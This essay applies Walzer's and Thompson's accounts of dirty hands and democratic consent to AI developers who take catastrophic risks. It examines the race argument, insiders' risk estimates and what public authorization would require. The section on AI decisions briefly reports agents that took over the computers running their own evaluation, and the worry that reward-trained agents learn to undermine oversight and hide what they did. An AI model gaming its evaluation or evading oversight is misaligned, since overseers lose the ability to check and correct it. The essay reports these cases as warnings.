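# Who could authorize catastrophic AI risk? Dennis Thompson's account of dirty hands in a democracy

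## What is a dirty-hands choice, and which AI decisions might be one?

In political philosophy, people have dirty hands when they do a serious wrong because it is, all things considered, the right or least bad thing to do. The phrase comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's play *Dirty Hands*, where a Communist leader asks whether anyone can govern innocently. The American political theorist Michael Walzer borrowed it for *Political Action* (1973), the essay that most later writers on the subject start from. He thought that even the best of those who govern cannot do so innocently.

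Some of the people who build the most capable AI systems believe those systems could kill a large part of humanity, but keep building them, partly because they think the alternative is worse. If they are right about both the danger and the alternative, they look much like Walzer's politicians. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in 1987 that officials in a democracy also need citizens' consent for such a wrong, which raises the question of who could consent to a danger that everyone on earth would share.

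### Walzer's two cases

Walzer describes a decent man running for office and asks us to assume that he ought to win. To do so, he has to make a deal with a dishonest ward boss, a local party fixer who can deliver votes, in exchange for school construction contracts over the next four years. The candidate hates the idea. Some of his supporters back him because they think he doesn't make such deals, and he may wonder whether he would be doing it for the cause or for himself. Walzer argues that we should hope he makes the deal anyway, and that we want *him* to make it because he knows it is wrong.

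In the other, harsher case, a politician wins office on a promise to end a long colonial war and flies to the colonial capital to negotiate. Terrorists have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the city, all set to explode within a day. His side has captured a rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where the bombs are. The politician believes torture is always wrong and said so often in his campaign, but he orders the man tortured.

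Walzer thinks this leader is guilty of a crime, even one committed for good reasons, so feeling bad about it is not enough. St Augustine's good soldier, by contrast, is sad about killing in a just war but, in Augustine's view, has done nothing wrong. The leader overrode the rule against torture, but the rule still applied. Walzer wrote that overridden rules "still stand". Philosophers use the term moral remainder for the wrong that still counts against a person after a justified choice, and that may call for remorse or repair. Walzer mostly described it as guilt, and noted that the philosopher Robert Nozick had suggested a duty to make reparations instead.

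### How can the right thing be wrong?

The standard objection is that this makes no sense, because if ordering the torture was right, it wasn't wrong, and if it was wrong, he shouldn't have done it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* explains the difficulty: the theorist claims that the whole act, in its context, was both right and wrong, rather than that it was right in some respects and wrong in others, or that a normally wrong act became acceptable here.

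Critics reject the idea of dirty hands for opposite reasons. Kai Nielsen held that the leader faces two evils and should pick the lesser one, and that he will feel guilty without being guilty. Absolutists hold that some acts, such as intentionally killing the innocent, are never right, so the leader should have refused.

Walzer's example of a firing squad offers a reply to Nielsen. Officers sometimes load a few of the rifles with blanks, so that no soldier knows whether he fired a fatal shot. If a soldier thinks the execution is just, the trick is a kindness, since it spares him guilt he doesn't deserve. But suppose a soldier believes the prisoner is innocent and joins the squad for some weighty political reason. If the blanks comfort him, he never took the prisoner's innocence seriously. Guilt sometimes comes from a belief about what one has done, and in those cases no trick or theory should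 be able to remove it.

This shows that we distinguish the two kinds of guilt, but it doesn't quite show that Nielsen is mistaken about which kind the leader has. Nick and de Wijze (2023) report in *50 Years of Dirty Hands* that many philosophers still reject the notion as incoherent, while others defend what Christopher Gowans named the Remainder Thesis, that a justified choice in a dilemma can still involve wrongdoing. A more modest version than Walzer's seems easier to defend, and someone who finds his paradox intolerable can still accept it. Whether the choice was justified is a question about what the leader should have done, and whether it was wrong can be a question about what he now owes the man he had tortured. Saving the people in the apartment buildings settles the first question but doesn't obviously settle the second.

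### The AI decisions

An AI developer makes a model through a training run, an enormous computation that adjusts the model's internal settings until it performs well. Large runs are expensive and can take months. Four decisions by a developer could carry a catastrophic AI risk, meaning a chance that an AI system causes or enables mass death or a lasting loss of human control over society. The developer can start a large training run, use the resulting model inside the company, release it to customers, or keep racing, which is a standing policy of doing the other three as fast as competitors do.

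Releasing a model is the decision outsiders see, and it matters most for misuse. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledged in the filing for its planned share sale that bad actors could use its models to develop weapons or mount cyberattacks. But developers could lose control of a model before releasing it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, pointed to the training method in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). Developers reward AI agents for high scores, and agents trained this way could learn to undermine human oversight and hide what they did. In his November lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he used the example of OpenAI agents that took over the computers running their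 own evaluation while they were still being tested.

Using AI models inside a company is also dangerous, because companies now use models to help build the next ones. Anthropic told investors that AI progress could outpace its "ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

None of this yet makes any of the four a dirty-hands choice. A company that ran a grave risk only for money would simply be doing wrong. To have dirty hands, it needs a reason good enough to make the step right, or the least bad option. Its leaders can appeal to the benefits, such as cures for diseases, but the reason that most resembles Walzer's cases is about rivals.

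### The race argument

The race argument is the claim that a developer should take a dangerous step because a worse or less careful rival would otherwise take it. In its strongest form, the argument is that several companies, in more than one country, can build the next generation of systems, and none of them can stop the others. If the most careful company stands down, less careful ones will build the systems anyway. The careful company also loses the benefits of a lead, such as using some of it for safety work, showing governments which precautions are practical, or bargaining for everyone to slow down together. The lead is hard to regain because money and talent go to the front-runner. So the company that stands down keeps its own hands clean but leaves everybody in more danger, much as Walzer's candidate would if he refused the ward boss's deal and lost an important election. Walzer saw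 the same pressure on politicians, for whom "it is the others who set the terms of the competition".

Companies reason this way. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as a statement that Anthropic won't slow development alone, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI systems to improve AI systems.

Every competitor in an AI race can argue that it should build the technology because it is the careful one, and they can't all be right. New Humanist noted in 2025 that AI leaders tend to trust their own future superintelligence to save humanity while being certain that a rival's will destroy it. Elon Musk accused Google DeepMind of dictatorial ambitions in 2016 and now holds that his own company can be trusted. Nick and de Wijze record a general worry that the idea of dirty hands gives bad actors a convenient excuse, and a race makes that excuse easy to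 find.

The other question is whether the rivals are as unstoppable as the argument requires. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano worried that China could steal American labs' work during a burst of rapid AI progress, so that labs that wanted to slow down no longer could. He took this concern about the race as a reason for labs to stop improving their algorithms now, until they can keep them secure. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. He admitted that few people share his view.

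### How large do insiders think the risk is?

People in the AI industry call their estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity their "p(doom)". When an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his in September 2025, he said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). By June 2025 Elon Musk had put the chance that AI destroys the world as high as 20%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). The same article quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who gave no figure but called the underlying risk "actually pretty high". These are spoken opinions with no time frame, and "really badly" could include outcomes well short of extinction.

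Researchers tend to give slightly more specific estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports this alongside the 10–20% chance of human extinction given by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI. Business Today's *'AI could end humanity in...'* reported in October 2026 that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, put the chance above 50% within ten years. New Humanist reports that in a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that superintelligence, if someone builds it, would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century.

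Christiano's estimates differ partly because they cover different events and conditions. On 9 September 2026 he put the chance of an irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. On 16 November he told Patel that the chance of an AI takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. The move from 4% to about 10% in under ten weeks looks like a real change of mind, and Constantin reports that a run of AI results in mathematics was part of the cause. In lectures earlier in November, he had given "maybe 20 percent" for a broader event, that within a year AI has left people dead, enslaved or caught in the collateral damage (Wilkins 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*). He also called takeover something like a coin flip if developers build as fast and as easily as they can.

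He was also the clearest about what his figures meant. He wrote that his September figures stated subjective beliefs and did not come from a model that yields precise or stable estimates. The same is true of the other individual figures. Unlike an airline's accident rate, which comes from counting flights and crashes, they are not based on a count of AI takeovers.

Sceptics think that makes the numbers close to worthless. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that p(doom) has no data behind it, makes a wild claim seem scientific, and distracts from what is really going on in the industry. Hinton partly agrees. He told CNN that anyone giving such a probability is "just making a wild guess", as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The highest guess in that article is 99.99%, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, one of the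 pioneers of today's AI methods, has put the risk well below 1%. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, sees no credible near-term scenario for extinction, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*.

The sceptics are right that these figures are not measurements, but that doesn't make the risk negligible, since LeCun's figure is a guess of the same kind. A leader who believes the chance is 10% and presses on has a moral problem whether or not the estimate is any good. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for the race argument. You can worry about a danger just by thinking it isn't tiny, but to justify taking the risk because a rival's version is worse, you need to compare a guess about your own work with a guess about a competitor's and trust the difference.

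### Risking a harm and doing one

Walzer's leader orders the torture of a prisoner who will certainly suffer but may not know where the bombs are. A developer that takes a catastrophic risk will most likely harm nobody. If the training run turns out fine, has the company wronged anyone?

Walzer rejects the view, which he finds in the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that a terrible political gamble is a crime only if it fails. He argues that outcomes have many causes and that a lucky one can't make a wrong act innocent. His reasoning seems correct for AI too. Two companies that run the same risk on the same evidence have treated everyone else identically, even if only one of them avoids disaster.

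So if there is a wrong, it lies in exposing people to the danger. Exposure alone can't be enough, because every driver exposes strangers to some risk and hardly anyone considers that a crime. The AI case differs because the possible loss is much larger and the people who would suffer it can't opt out. Walzer made part of this point when he wrote that the politician takes chances that endanger the rest of us, and that politics "is his adventure. It is not always ours."

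A serious objection to calling these choices dirty hands is that AI developers don't intend a catastrophe. The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein studied aid agencies whose food and medicine armed factions exploited in refugee camps. The agencies contributed to great harm, but they didn't intend it and other people inflicted it, so she proposed the term "spattered hands" instead. Her term may fit AI developers better when the danger is misuse by criminals. But when the danger is that the company's own system escapes control, no outsider inflicts the harm, and the company knowingly creates the risk even though it hopes nothing comes of it. Calling that dirty hands stretches Walzer's idea, and it works only if imposing a large enough risk on people wrongs them.

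### An invented case

Suppose a company is about to start its next large training run, and its leaders estimate a 1% chance that the run ends in a global catastrophe. They believe that if they hold back, a rival will do a run instead, with a 3% chance of catastrophe. Nobody outside the company has approved the plan.

If the catastrophe would kill everyone, about eight billion people, the expected death toll is 80 million from the company's run and 240 million from the rival's. Going ahead looks like by far the lesser evil.

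The argument depends mostly on the words "in its place". If the company and the rival both go ahead, and the two dangers are independent, the total risk is 1 − (0.99 × 0.97), or just under 4%, which is higher than if the company had stayed out. If the rival is certain to run when the company holds back, going ahead lowers the total risk only if it has at least about a one in three chance of making the rival stand down. If the company's run would certainly keep the rival out, going ahead lowers the risk only if the rival had more than a one in three chance of running if the company had held back.

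On the leaders' own assumptions, going ahead is the less dangerous choice, but it still exposes eight billion people to a 1% chance of catastrophe without their consent. If the rival would also have held back, the company loses that defence and has endangered all of them to be first.

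## What does Thompson say consent changes?

The company in that example endangered eight billion people without asking any of them, and neither of Walzer's politicians asks the voters. In "Democratic Dirty Hands", the opening chapter of *Political Ethics and Public Office* (1987), Dennis Thompson complained that writers on dirty hands had missed "the difference that democracy makes". They had studied princes who broke moral rules for reasons of state and, more recently, revolutionaries facing terrible choices, and neither group had voters to answer to.

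### The argument

Thompson starts from the premise that officials in a democracy hold power that citizens have lent them and are supposed to use it with the citizens' consent. So an official who is about to do a necessary wrong must also decide whether to get that consent first. In *Political Accountability and Moral Pollution* (2014), Stephen de Wijze quotes the passage in which Thompson works out what follows.

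Thompson writes that officials who get consent are "not uniquely guilty in the way the problem in its traditional form presumes". The act is still wrong, but the leader is no longer the only one responsible for it, because he acted "not only in our name but on our principles".

Officials who don't get consent commit a second wrong by violating the democratic process. Thompson adds that they "cast doubt on the justifiability of the decision itself", because they have damaged the conditions people need to judge it.

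Nick (2019), in *The Problem of Dirty Hands in Democracies*, illustrates the further wrong with John Major, the British prime minister. In 1993 a leak revealed that he had been in secret contact with the IRA, the armed group fighting British rule in Northern Ireland. Only weeks before, he had told parliament that talking to them would turn his stomach. If negotiating with terrorists was wrong but justified by the hope of peace, Major still had to choose between admitting to the talks, which might have wrecked them, and hiding them behind a show of disgust. Hiding them also wronged the citizens, who couldn't hold him to account for talks they didn't know about. Nick concludes that this wrong must be counted in the original decision to negotiate. If the talks could only work in secret, Major had to think that peace justified both the negotiating and the deceit.

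Thompson also makes a separate point about doubt, and in the passage he leaves open that an unauthorized decision could be right. But citizens who never heard the leader's reasons can't dispute them, and a leader who never had to give his reasons may not find out which of them were bad. De Wijze at one point states the argument more strongly, so that the rightness of an official's act depends on the democratic will. But he also reports that Thompson accepts that democratic officials get dirty hands, for example when they lie to protect the economy, which fits the milder version better.

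Even the milder version is awkward for AI developers. In the invented case, the leaders' defence depends entirely on the gap between their own 1% risk and the rival's 3%. Engineers at the rival company would probably dispute the 3%, and independent safety researchers might dispute both figures. If the company keeps its figures secret, nobody can challenge them, so its leaders have little reason to trust the gap.

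Suppose the company publishes its estimates and reasoning, waits for criticism, and then goes ahead without anyone's approval. It has acted without consent, but it hasn't made the decision harder to judge. So an official or a company can be guilty of one half of Thompson's charge without the other. Some people in the AI industry, including Paul Christiano, already state their fears in public. That counts in their favour on the question of judgment, but it doesn't give them anyone's permission.

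### Whose consent?

The common summary of Thompson's view, that an act is legitimate only if the people who bear its consequences authorize it, goes well beyond what he wrote. Constituents are the people an authorizer speaks for, such as a country's voters. Risk-bearers are the people who would be harmed if things went wrong, whether or not anyone speaks for them. The two groups can be entirely different people.

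Thompson writes about constituents throughout. He describes consent as the "consent of citizens", the further wrong as one done to the democratic process, and the "we" in whose name officials act as the people who gave them power.

The tortured prisoner bears the worst consequence of the leader's order without having authorized it, and Thompson's argument doesn't require his consent. If the voters at home had approved of torture in such cases, the leader would have met Thompson's demand for consent, and the prisoner would have suffered just as much.

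The common summary would also eliminate the problem it is meant to describe. De Wijze counts the justified violation of persons or cherished values among the features of a dirty-hands case. If victims had to agree beforehand, the prisoner would refuse and the leader could never order the torture. If the prisoner did agree, it would be hard to say what wrong the leader would have to feel guilty about.

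The summary is closer to the view of the American philosopher John Dewey, who, as Nick recounts, thought that everyone affected by social institutions must have a share in producing and managing them. This is a version of the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Dewey's main follower in this debate is David Shugarman, who rejects the idea of democratic dirty hands altogether.

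Thompson does stretch the idea of a constituent a little. In *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, a review of Thompson's book, Dobel (1988) reports that Thompson chides legislators for neglecting constituents who do not vote or are otherwise powerless. But those people are still members of the legislator's own political community. Thompson at least acknowledges the difficulty in *Political Ethics*, a later overview of the field, where he includes among the field's problems the question of which laws are justified when citizens belong to different nations.

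For AI, we have to consider the wider group. Citizens who approve of torture are usually safe from it, but those who approve of a catastrophic AI risk endanger themselves along with everyone else. Their consent therefore serves two purposes that are easy to confuse.

People who consent to a wrong done to somebody else can share the guilt for it, which is the role of consent Thompson describes. De Wijze points out that if citizens knowingly authorize a politician to break a moral principle, the special democratic wrong disappears, but the ordinary wrong may well remain. By consenting, people can also waive a complaint of their own. A patient who understands the danger of an operation and agrees to it isn't wronged by the risk, even if the operation kills her.

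Suppose American voters approved a training run with a 1% chance of killing everyone. Those who voted yes would have waived their own complaint, and they would share responsibility for endangering everyone else. A farmer in Kenya would still have her complaint, and it would now also be against the millions of Americans who voted yes.

Thompson's argument isn't enough for the AI case by itself. He thinks officials need citizens' consent because their power comes from citizens, and the farmer in Kenya gave no power to any American official or company. Her complaint depends on a separate premise, that imposing a grave risk on people who have no say and can't opt out wrongs them. That premise is plausible, but someone could reject it and still accept everything in Thompson's chapter. His point about judgment extends to her more easily. If a decision's justification depends on how much danger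 it puts people in, it seems odd to exclude most of those people from the argument about whether the danger is worth it.

### How consent spreads the guilt

If officials who act with consent aren't uniquely guilty, others must share the guilt. David Archard argues that when citizens authorize politicians to act in their name, what the politicians do is ultimately the citizens' own doing. De Wijze reports that Martin Hollis thought the public's hands were as dirty as the politician's, while Archard thinks citizens "escape full but not all complicity", because politicians are closer to the act, choose it for themselves and can get it wrong. De Wijze sides with Archard, and that seems right, since Walzer's leader gave the order when he could have refused, and no individual voter had that choice.

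Nick goes further and distinguishes between citizens. She sets out four conditions for moral responsibility. A person must have contributed to the outcome, done so voluntarily, known or been able to know what was going on, and had the mental capacity to understand it. Children fail the last condition. Someone who campaigned for the policy meets all four more fully than someone who merely lives in the country, though Nick thinks even minor contributors can share some responsibility.

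Knowledge is the difficult condition, because officials often do their dirtiest work in secret. Nick quotes Thompson as saying that citizens who cannot know what officials have done cannot, in any substantial sense, approve of it. She replies that citizens contrive their own ignorance when they set up or maintain a system that lets politicians act without telling them. Archard calls the same attitude a collective bad faith, in which most people know that secret services do unpleasant things but would prefer to hear nothing more about it.

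Kirby (2023) points out in *The Institutional Laundry* that writers on the subject, including Archard and Eric Beerbohm, tend to conflate two ways in which guilt could reach the public. One is agency, in the legal sense. A principal, such as an employer, is culpable for what an agent does if the principal consented to the relationship, controls the agent and gave the instructions. Kirby admits that elections look like a weak version of this, because voters give no binding instructions and have little control between elections. He accepts the comparison only for the sake of argument.

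The other route is complicity, where someone knowingly supports another person's wrongdoing with votes, money or work. Complicity doesn't depend on authorization at all.

The difference matters because agents sometimes exceed their instructions. Kirby's example is the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala, which the government and the United Nations set up in 2007 to fight corruption. By 2017 it had helped bring more than 120 cases and implicated over 1,540 people. It then found evidence that the president's son and brother had misappropriated about $14,000. The president had the power to end the commission, and its head, Iván Velásquez, had reason to think he would use it. The commission had promised the public that politics would not influence its investigations, but keeping that promise over such a small sum could lead the president to shut it down.

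If Velásquez had persuaded his senior colleagues to drop the case in secret, the decision would have been the commission's, and on the usual theory the Guatemalan public would have shared its guilt. If he had instead quietly stalled the case himself, against the commission's policy, Kirby argues that he alone would have been guilty, provided the commission had taken reasonable care to prevent such acts and disciplined him if it found out. Velásquez actually went ahead with the investigation, and the president shut the commission down. Kirby suggests that stalling the case alone would have been more praiseworthy.

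The recommendation is strange, since it rewards the institution for having someone else break its rules. But Kirby's general point about unauthorized acts looks sound. Applied to AI, it means that if nobody outside a company has approved a dangerous training run, the company can't pass any of the guilt to the public by saying it acted as the public's agent. The public also keeps its full right to blame the company, because it never approved the run. According to Kirby, Thompson is among those who think that citizens who share in a wrong at least appear to lose their standing to punish the official who did it.

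People who never authorized the risk might still be complicit in it. Someone who pays for a chatbot every month, knowing that the company uses the money to race towards systems its own leaders call dangerous, is supporting the race in a small way. It is unclear how much that matters. One subscription makes almost no difference, but the same is true of one vote, and most writers on democratic dirty hands don't excuse voters for that reason.

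### Is the whole idea a contradiction?

Shugarman, as de Wijze reports, compares democratic dirty hands to the idea of a "free slave". He is criticizing Walzer's example of the candidate and the ward boss. He argues that a politician who rigs votes has undermined the election that was supposed to give him the right to govern, so his good intentions can't justify what he did. Nick traces the idea that undemocratic means spoil a democratic end to Martin Luther King, who said that a good tree can't grow from a bad seed.

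Sharon Sutherland objects to the picture of a lone leader agonising over what is best for everyone. She argues that one person's hurried judgment under great uncertainty is unreliable, and doubts that such people usually find the least harmful option. She would replace their judgment with public rules and institutions. The philosopher Sissela Bok similarly argues that the police may deceive suspects because citizens, through their institutions, have debated and approved the practice in advance.

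De Wijze replies that these critics ask too much of democracy. He says a democracy needs leaders who get their power from voters, a rule of law that applies equally to everyone, and politicians who remain accountable to citizens. These conditions don't guarantee that an honest and lawful option will always be available. Sometimes there is no time to consult anyone, and sometimes consulting would defeat the purpose. He says democratic government is "not a suicide pact". He also argues that committees and legislatures can get dirty hands, not just lone heroes. In theory, so could an entire electorate, by voting for a humanitarian war that it knew would kill many innocent people.

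He notes that Shugarman concedes much of the point anyway, by accepting a "defensible" kind of dirty hands when people are under attack or every other avenue has failed. On Nick's reading, Sutherland's position is milder still, since she allows that leaders may have to skip public debate in an emergency, provided they face that debate afterwards.

Nick adds a counterexample to Shugarman from the film *Lincoln*. The president in the film deceives several factions in his own party about peace talks with the South to get the amendment abolishing slavery through Congress. He also raises the prospect of government jobs with opponents who have just lost their seats. The amendment narrowly passes. Lincoln has denied his colleagues an informed choice, but a country that has freed its slaves by trickery is still more democratic than one that keeps them. The example seems decisive against the claim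 that undemocratic means can never serve a democratic end. It is weaker against another critic, Maureen Ramsay, who on Nick's account argues that in practice such means always do democracy more harm than good. A film can't show what happens in practice, and Nick leaves aside whether this one is historically accurate.

These replies help an AI developer less than they help a politician. De Wijze's strongest cases leave no time to ask for consent. Walzer's bombs will go off within the day, but a large training run takes months. In Nick's example, Lincoln lies to extend democracy, which is not the purpose of a training run. Sutherland's worry about judgment applies especially to AI companies, since each competitor in the race is liable to think of itself as the careful one. Her remedy, a public debate after the event, also assumes that people will survive to hold it.

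### From officials to executives

Thompson was writing about public officials, and a company's chief executive isn't one. Nobody elected her, and her power comes from the company's owners. Walzer similarly distinguished politicians from other entrepreneurs who hustle and lie, partly because politicians act on our behalf and in our name. Dobel quotes Thompson's remark that we judge officials by different principles from people who act "for themselves and for less inclusive groups". A company is a less inclusive group, so Thompson's account seems not to apply at all outside government.

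The further wrong Thompson describes is a breach of trust. Citizens lend an official power on certain terms, and the official breaks those terms. An executive who starts a dangerous training run without public approval hasn't breached voters' trust in that way, because they never entrusted her with power.

But consent also gives the official permission that a private person lacks. We let police officers tap phones and soldiers kill people, which would be crimes if the rest of us did them, largely because citizens have authorized them. Suppose a rich man in Walzer's colonial capital hears about the bombs, kidnaps the rebel leader and tortures him in a cellar. He may save the same people the politician would have saved. Most people would still ask what right he had to do it, and hardly anyone would think he has less to answer for because he had no voters to betray. An AI executive who takes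 a catastrophic risk on her own judgment is more like the rich man than the politician.

Company leaders who make the race argument are more like public officials, because they claim to be acting for other people, which a company that only wants to make money does not. If they take a dangerous step on the grounds that everybody would otherwise be in more danger, they are giving a public official's reason without a public official's mandate. By Walzer's own standard, they are no longer like other entrepreneurs. Thompson's account therefore applies to them with more force, although the charge changes from betraying a trust to assuming one that nobody gave them.

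Chemical plants and car makers also impose risks on strangers without holding referendums, and we don't accuse them of usurping authority. But they work under safety laws that elected legislators passed with those dangers in mind, and a society can survive the worst chemical accident and punish the people responsible. AI companies operate under laws too, but probably few of the legislators who passed them were thinking of a 1% chance that everyone dies.

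Thompson didn't write only about officeholders. The bookseller Akademika reproduces a description of the book that mentions doctors, lawyers, social workers and journalists, whose work often brings them into public life. That is weak evidence about executives. His account of personal responsibility is more useful, because he developed it for large organizations where everyone can blame somebody else. In Dobel's summary, an official is responsible for an outcome only if he helped to cause it and didn't act in ignorance or under compulsion. Someone counts as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without what he did or failed to do.

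The executives in the invented case can't plead ignorance, since they made the 1% estimate themselves. If their run ends in catastrophe, they also can't say it would have happened anyway because the rival would have done a run in their place. On their own figures, the rival's run had a 97% chance of going well, so the catastrophe almost certainly would not have happened without them. Nor did competition compel them in the usual sense of the word. Losing the race would have hurt the company badly, but it could have accepted the loss, and compulsion usually means more than having a bad alternative. Thompson also thought that people who push a policy through are more responsible than those who fight it, so an engineer who argued against the run is less responsible than the executive who ordered it.

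## When does approval count as authorization?

The executives in the invented case had nobody's approval. Most officials who do wrong for good reasons can point to some kind of approval, such as an election they won, a budget that passed, or a lack of complaints. But a lot of approval isn't authorization. Approval authorizes an act only when it means the official acts on behalf of the people who approve, so that they share responsibility for the act.

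Nick quotes Thompson's remark about citizens who cannot know what officials have done. The remark applies to disapproval as well as approval. An official who keeps a decision secret can't treat the public's silence as approval, since the public didn't know there was anything to object to.

### Four tests

Thompson and his critics together raise four questions about anyone who claims to authorize a dangerous act. Do they represent the people who bear the risk? Do they know what they are approving? Can they refuse? Must they answer for the result?

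The questions about knowing and refusing follow from Thompson's conditions for responsibility, as Dobel summarizes them. Anyone who shares responsibility for an act by approving it should have to meet the same conditions as the person who does it. A senator who votes for a budget line without knowing that it pays for a dangerous experiment hasn't approved the experiment. If the experiment would go ahead however she voted, her vote changed nothing. The case is harder if she could have found out and preferred not to. She may deserve blame for that, but it doesn't mean she authorized the experiment.

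People can know what they are approving without knowing every detail. In his overview of political ethics, Thompson argues that officials can't plead ignorance of a subordinate's particular mistake if they should have known such mistakes were likely, for example because everyone had strong incentives to finish fast. A similar standard seems right for approvers. Legislators don't need to understand how a training run works, but they need to know roughly how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and why the people proposing the run think it is worth the danger.

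Thompson also thinks that democracy changes the question about dirty hands from how to discipline a leader to how citizens can hold leaders accountable. Approvers who act for other people need to be accountable too. Sagar argues in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007) that committees overseeing state secrets on the public's behalf shift the threat of abuse without removing it. Their members can't tell the public what they learn, so a majority may collude with a president of its own party or use its access to embarrass one from the other party.

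The question about speaking for the people who bear the risk goes beyond Thompson, whose argument depends only on citizens. The reason to include it is the complaint of the farmer in Kenya, and someone who rejects that complaint can drop this question and keep the others.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) describes a small case that comes close to passing all four. You are in the back of a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks your permission to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You know the odds, you can say no, and you will be in the crash if there is one. You can speak for your family about as well as anyone can, though it would be better to ask them. Häggström thinks any sane passenger would decline.

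That sort of consent is impractical when many people are affected. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson on extending informed consent, the standard doctors follow, to large engineering projects. If every affected person has a veto, hardly any such project can go ahead. Without a veto, nobody can opt out, so Hansson thinks "informed consent" is the wrong name for what they give. Häggström concludes that AI companies need the democratic consent of the whole population. He says this would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and in 2025 he saw neither condition met.

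Collective consent is weaker than a passenger's consent, because it also binds the people who voted no. We accept this for taxes and speed limits, partly because the people who lose a vote survive and can win a later one.

### Approving a single act

Approval of one particular act, given beforehand, comes closest to the taxi case. Sissela Bok's rule that citizens must agree to deception in advance, read strictly, seems to require this kind of approval. An AI company following a similar rule would publish its plan for a training run, with its own and outsiders' estimates of the danger, and wait for an answer. A body that voted on such a plan would know a lot, and its approval would mean something if it could also stop the run by voting no.

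People who approve something can usually change their minds later. A patient can stop a treatment halfway, and voters who dislike a law can elect people to repeal it. But nobody can take back their approval of a training run that has ended in catastrophe.

This makes the approval weaker, though not worthless. We treat a kidney donor's consent as valid even though she can't have the kidney back, but doctors make sure she understands what she is giving up, and it is only her own kidney. An electorate that approves a 1% chance of extinction also commits people who haven't voted yet, including children, and accepts the same chance that there will never be another election. De Wijze recalls Karl Popper's "paradox of democracy", in which a majority votes for a tyrant who then destroys the system that elected him. Most democrats would say that the majority had no right to do that, even if it followed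 the rules. Accepting a small chance of a similar result is less bad, but a bare majority still seems too little to authorize it. Many constitutions already require more than a bare majority for changes that later majorities would find hard to undo.

### Approving a policy

Citizens can't vote on every dangerous act, and officials can't describe some acts in public without undermining them. Thompson and his co-author Amy Gutmann therefore allow citizens to approve a policy in advance while its details stay secret. Everyone must know that the secret exists, and citizens must be able to review the details afterwards. In Sagar's example, a government that wanted secret prisons would need approval to have them but wouldn't have to discuss any particular prison. *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* quotes Thompson's phrase for the idea, "second order publicity about first order secrecy".

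AI companies could use this arrangement. They have good reason not to publish their methods, since a less careful rival could copy them. The public could approve training runs that independent assessors judge to be below some level of risk, without seeing the code.

Sagar objects that if officials decide what counts as a detail, they can call almost anything one. When he wrote, the American government had spent half a century refusing to release even general information about its intelligence budget. William Colby, a former Director of Central Intelligence, told Congress that publishing a single figure would immediately start a debate about what it included and why it went up or down. That debate seems like a good reason to publish the figure. Even committees that are supposed to see the details may not. Most members of the US Senate's intelligence committee learned about the president's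 warrantless wiretapping from the news.

An AI company that treated its risk estimate as a trade secret would be doing much the same thing as Colby. Citizens can approve a policy without knowing where the computers are, but they have to know how much risk the policy allows.

People who approve a policy also have to know how often it allows the risk. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI, and put his own at 2%. Aaronson's figure covers AI development as a whole, and Häggström warns against applying it to each new model. If every release carries an independent 2% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* releases is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 18% for ten releases and 51% for 35.

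The risks may not be independent. Suppose the 2% reflects doubt about a single fact, such as whether the usual training methods produce systems that turn against their developers. Then each safe release is evidence that the next will be safe, and the total risk could stay near 2% however many releases there are. But later models will be more capable, so the risk per release could also rise. Either way, people who approve a limit of 2% per release have little idea of the total risk they are accepting. To keep the total at 2% over 35 independent releases, they would have to limit the risk of each to about 0.06%, or roughly one in 1,700. They would also have to count every company's releases, since a catastrophe caused by one company's model harms everybody.

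General approval therefore needs a limit on the total and a date by which someone has to ask again. Even then, the limit may not hold. In the Blog of the APA's *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska argues that if a grave enough threat lets officials override a principle, each unforeseen threat becomes a reason to lower the bar. She borrows an example from the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, in which a government lists every emergency that would justify suspending the law, then faces one that isn't on the list. The government can say that this emergency is a reason to set the list aside. In an AI race, rivals' new models could create such an emergency every few months.

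### Approving afterwards

Officials who couldn't seek approval beforehand can still face the public later. De Wijze suggests that they could appear before a committee, stand trial, or reveal what they did and run for re-election. He admits that this is hard to do well, because the people judging them need to know how serious the threat was, what the leader intended and what happened. Some guilty officials will go unpunished, and some who made a justified choice will be punished unfairly. The evidence may also be unavailable. Sagar notes that officials destroyed incriminating documents in the Iran-Contra affair, the 1980s scandal over secret American arms sales to Iran, and that the executive branch decides when to declassify whatever survives.

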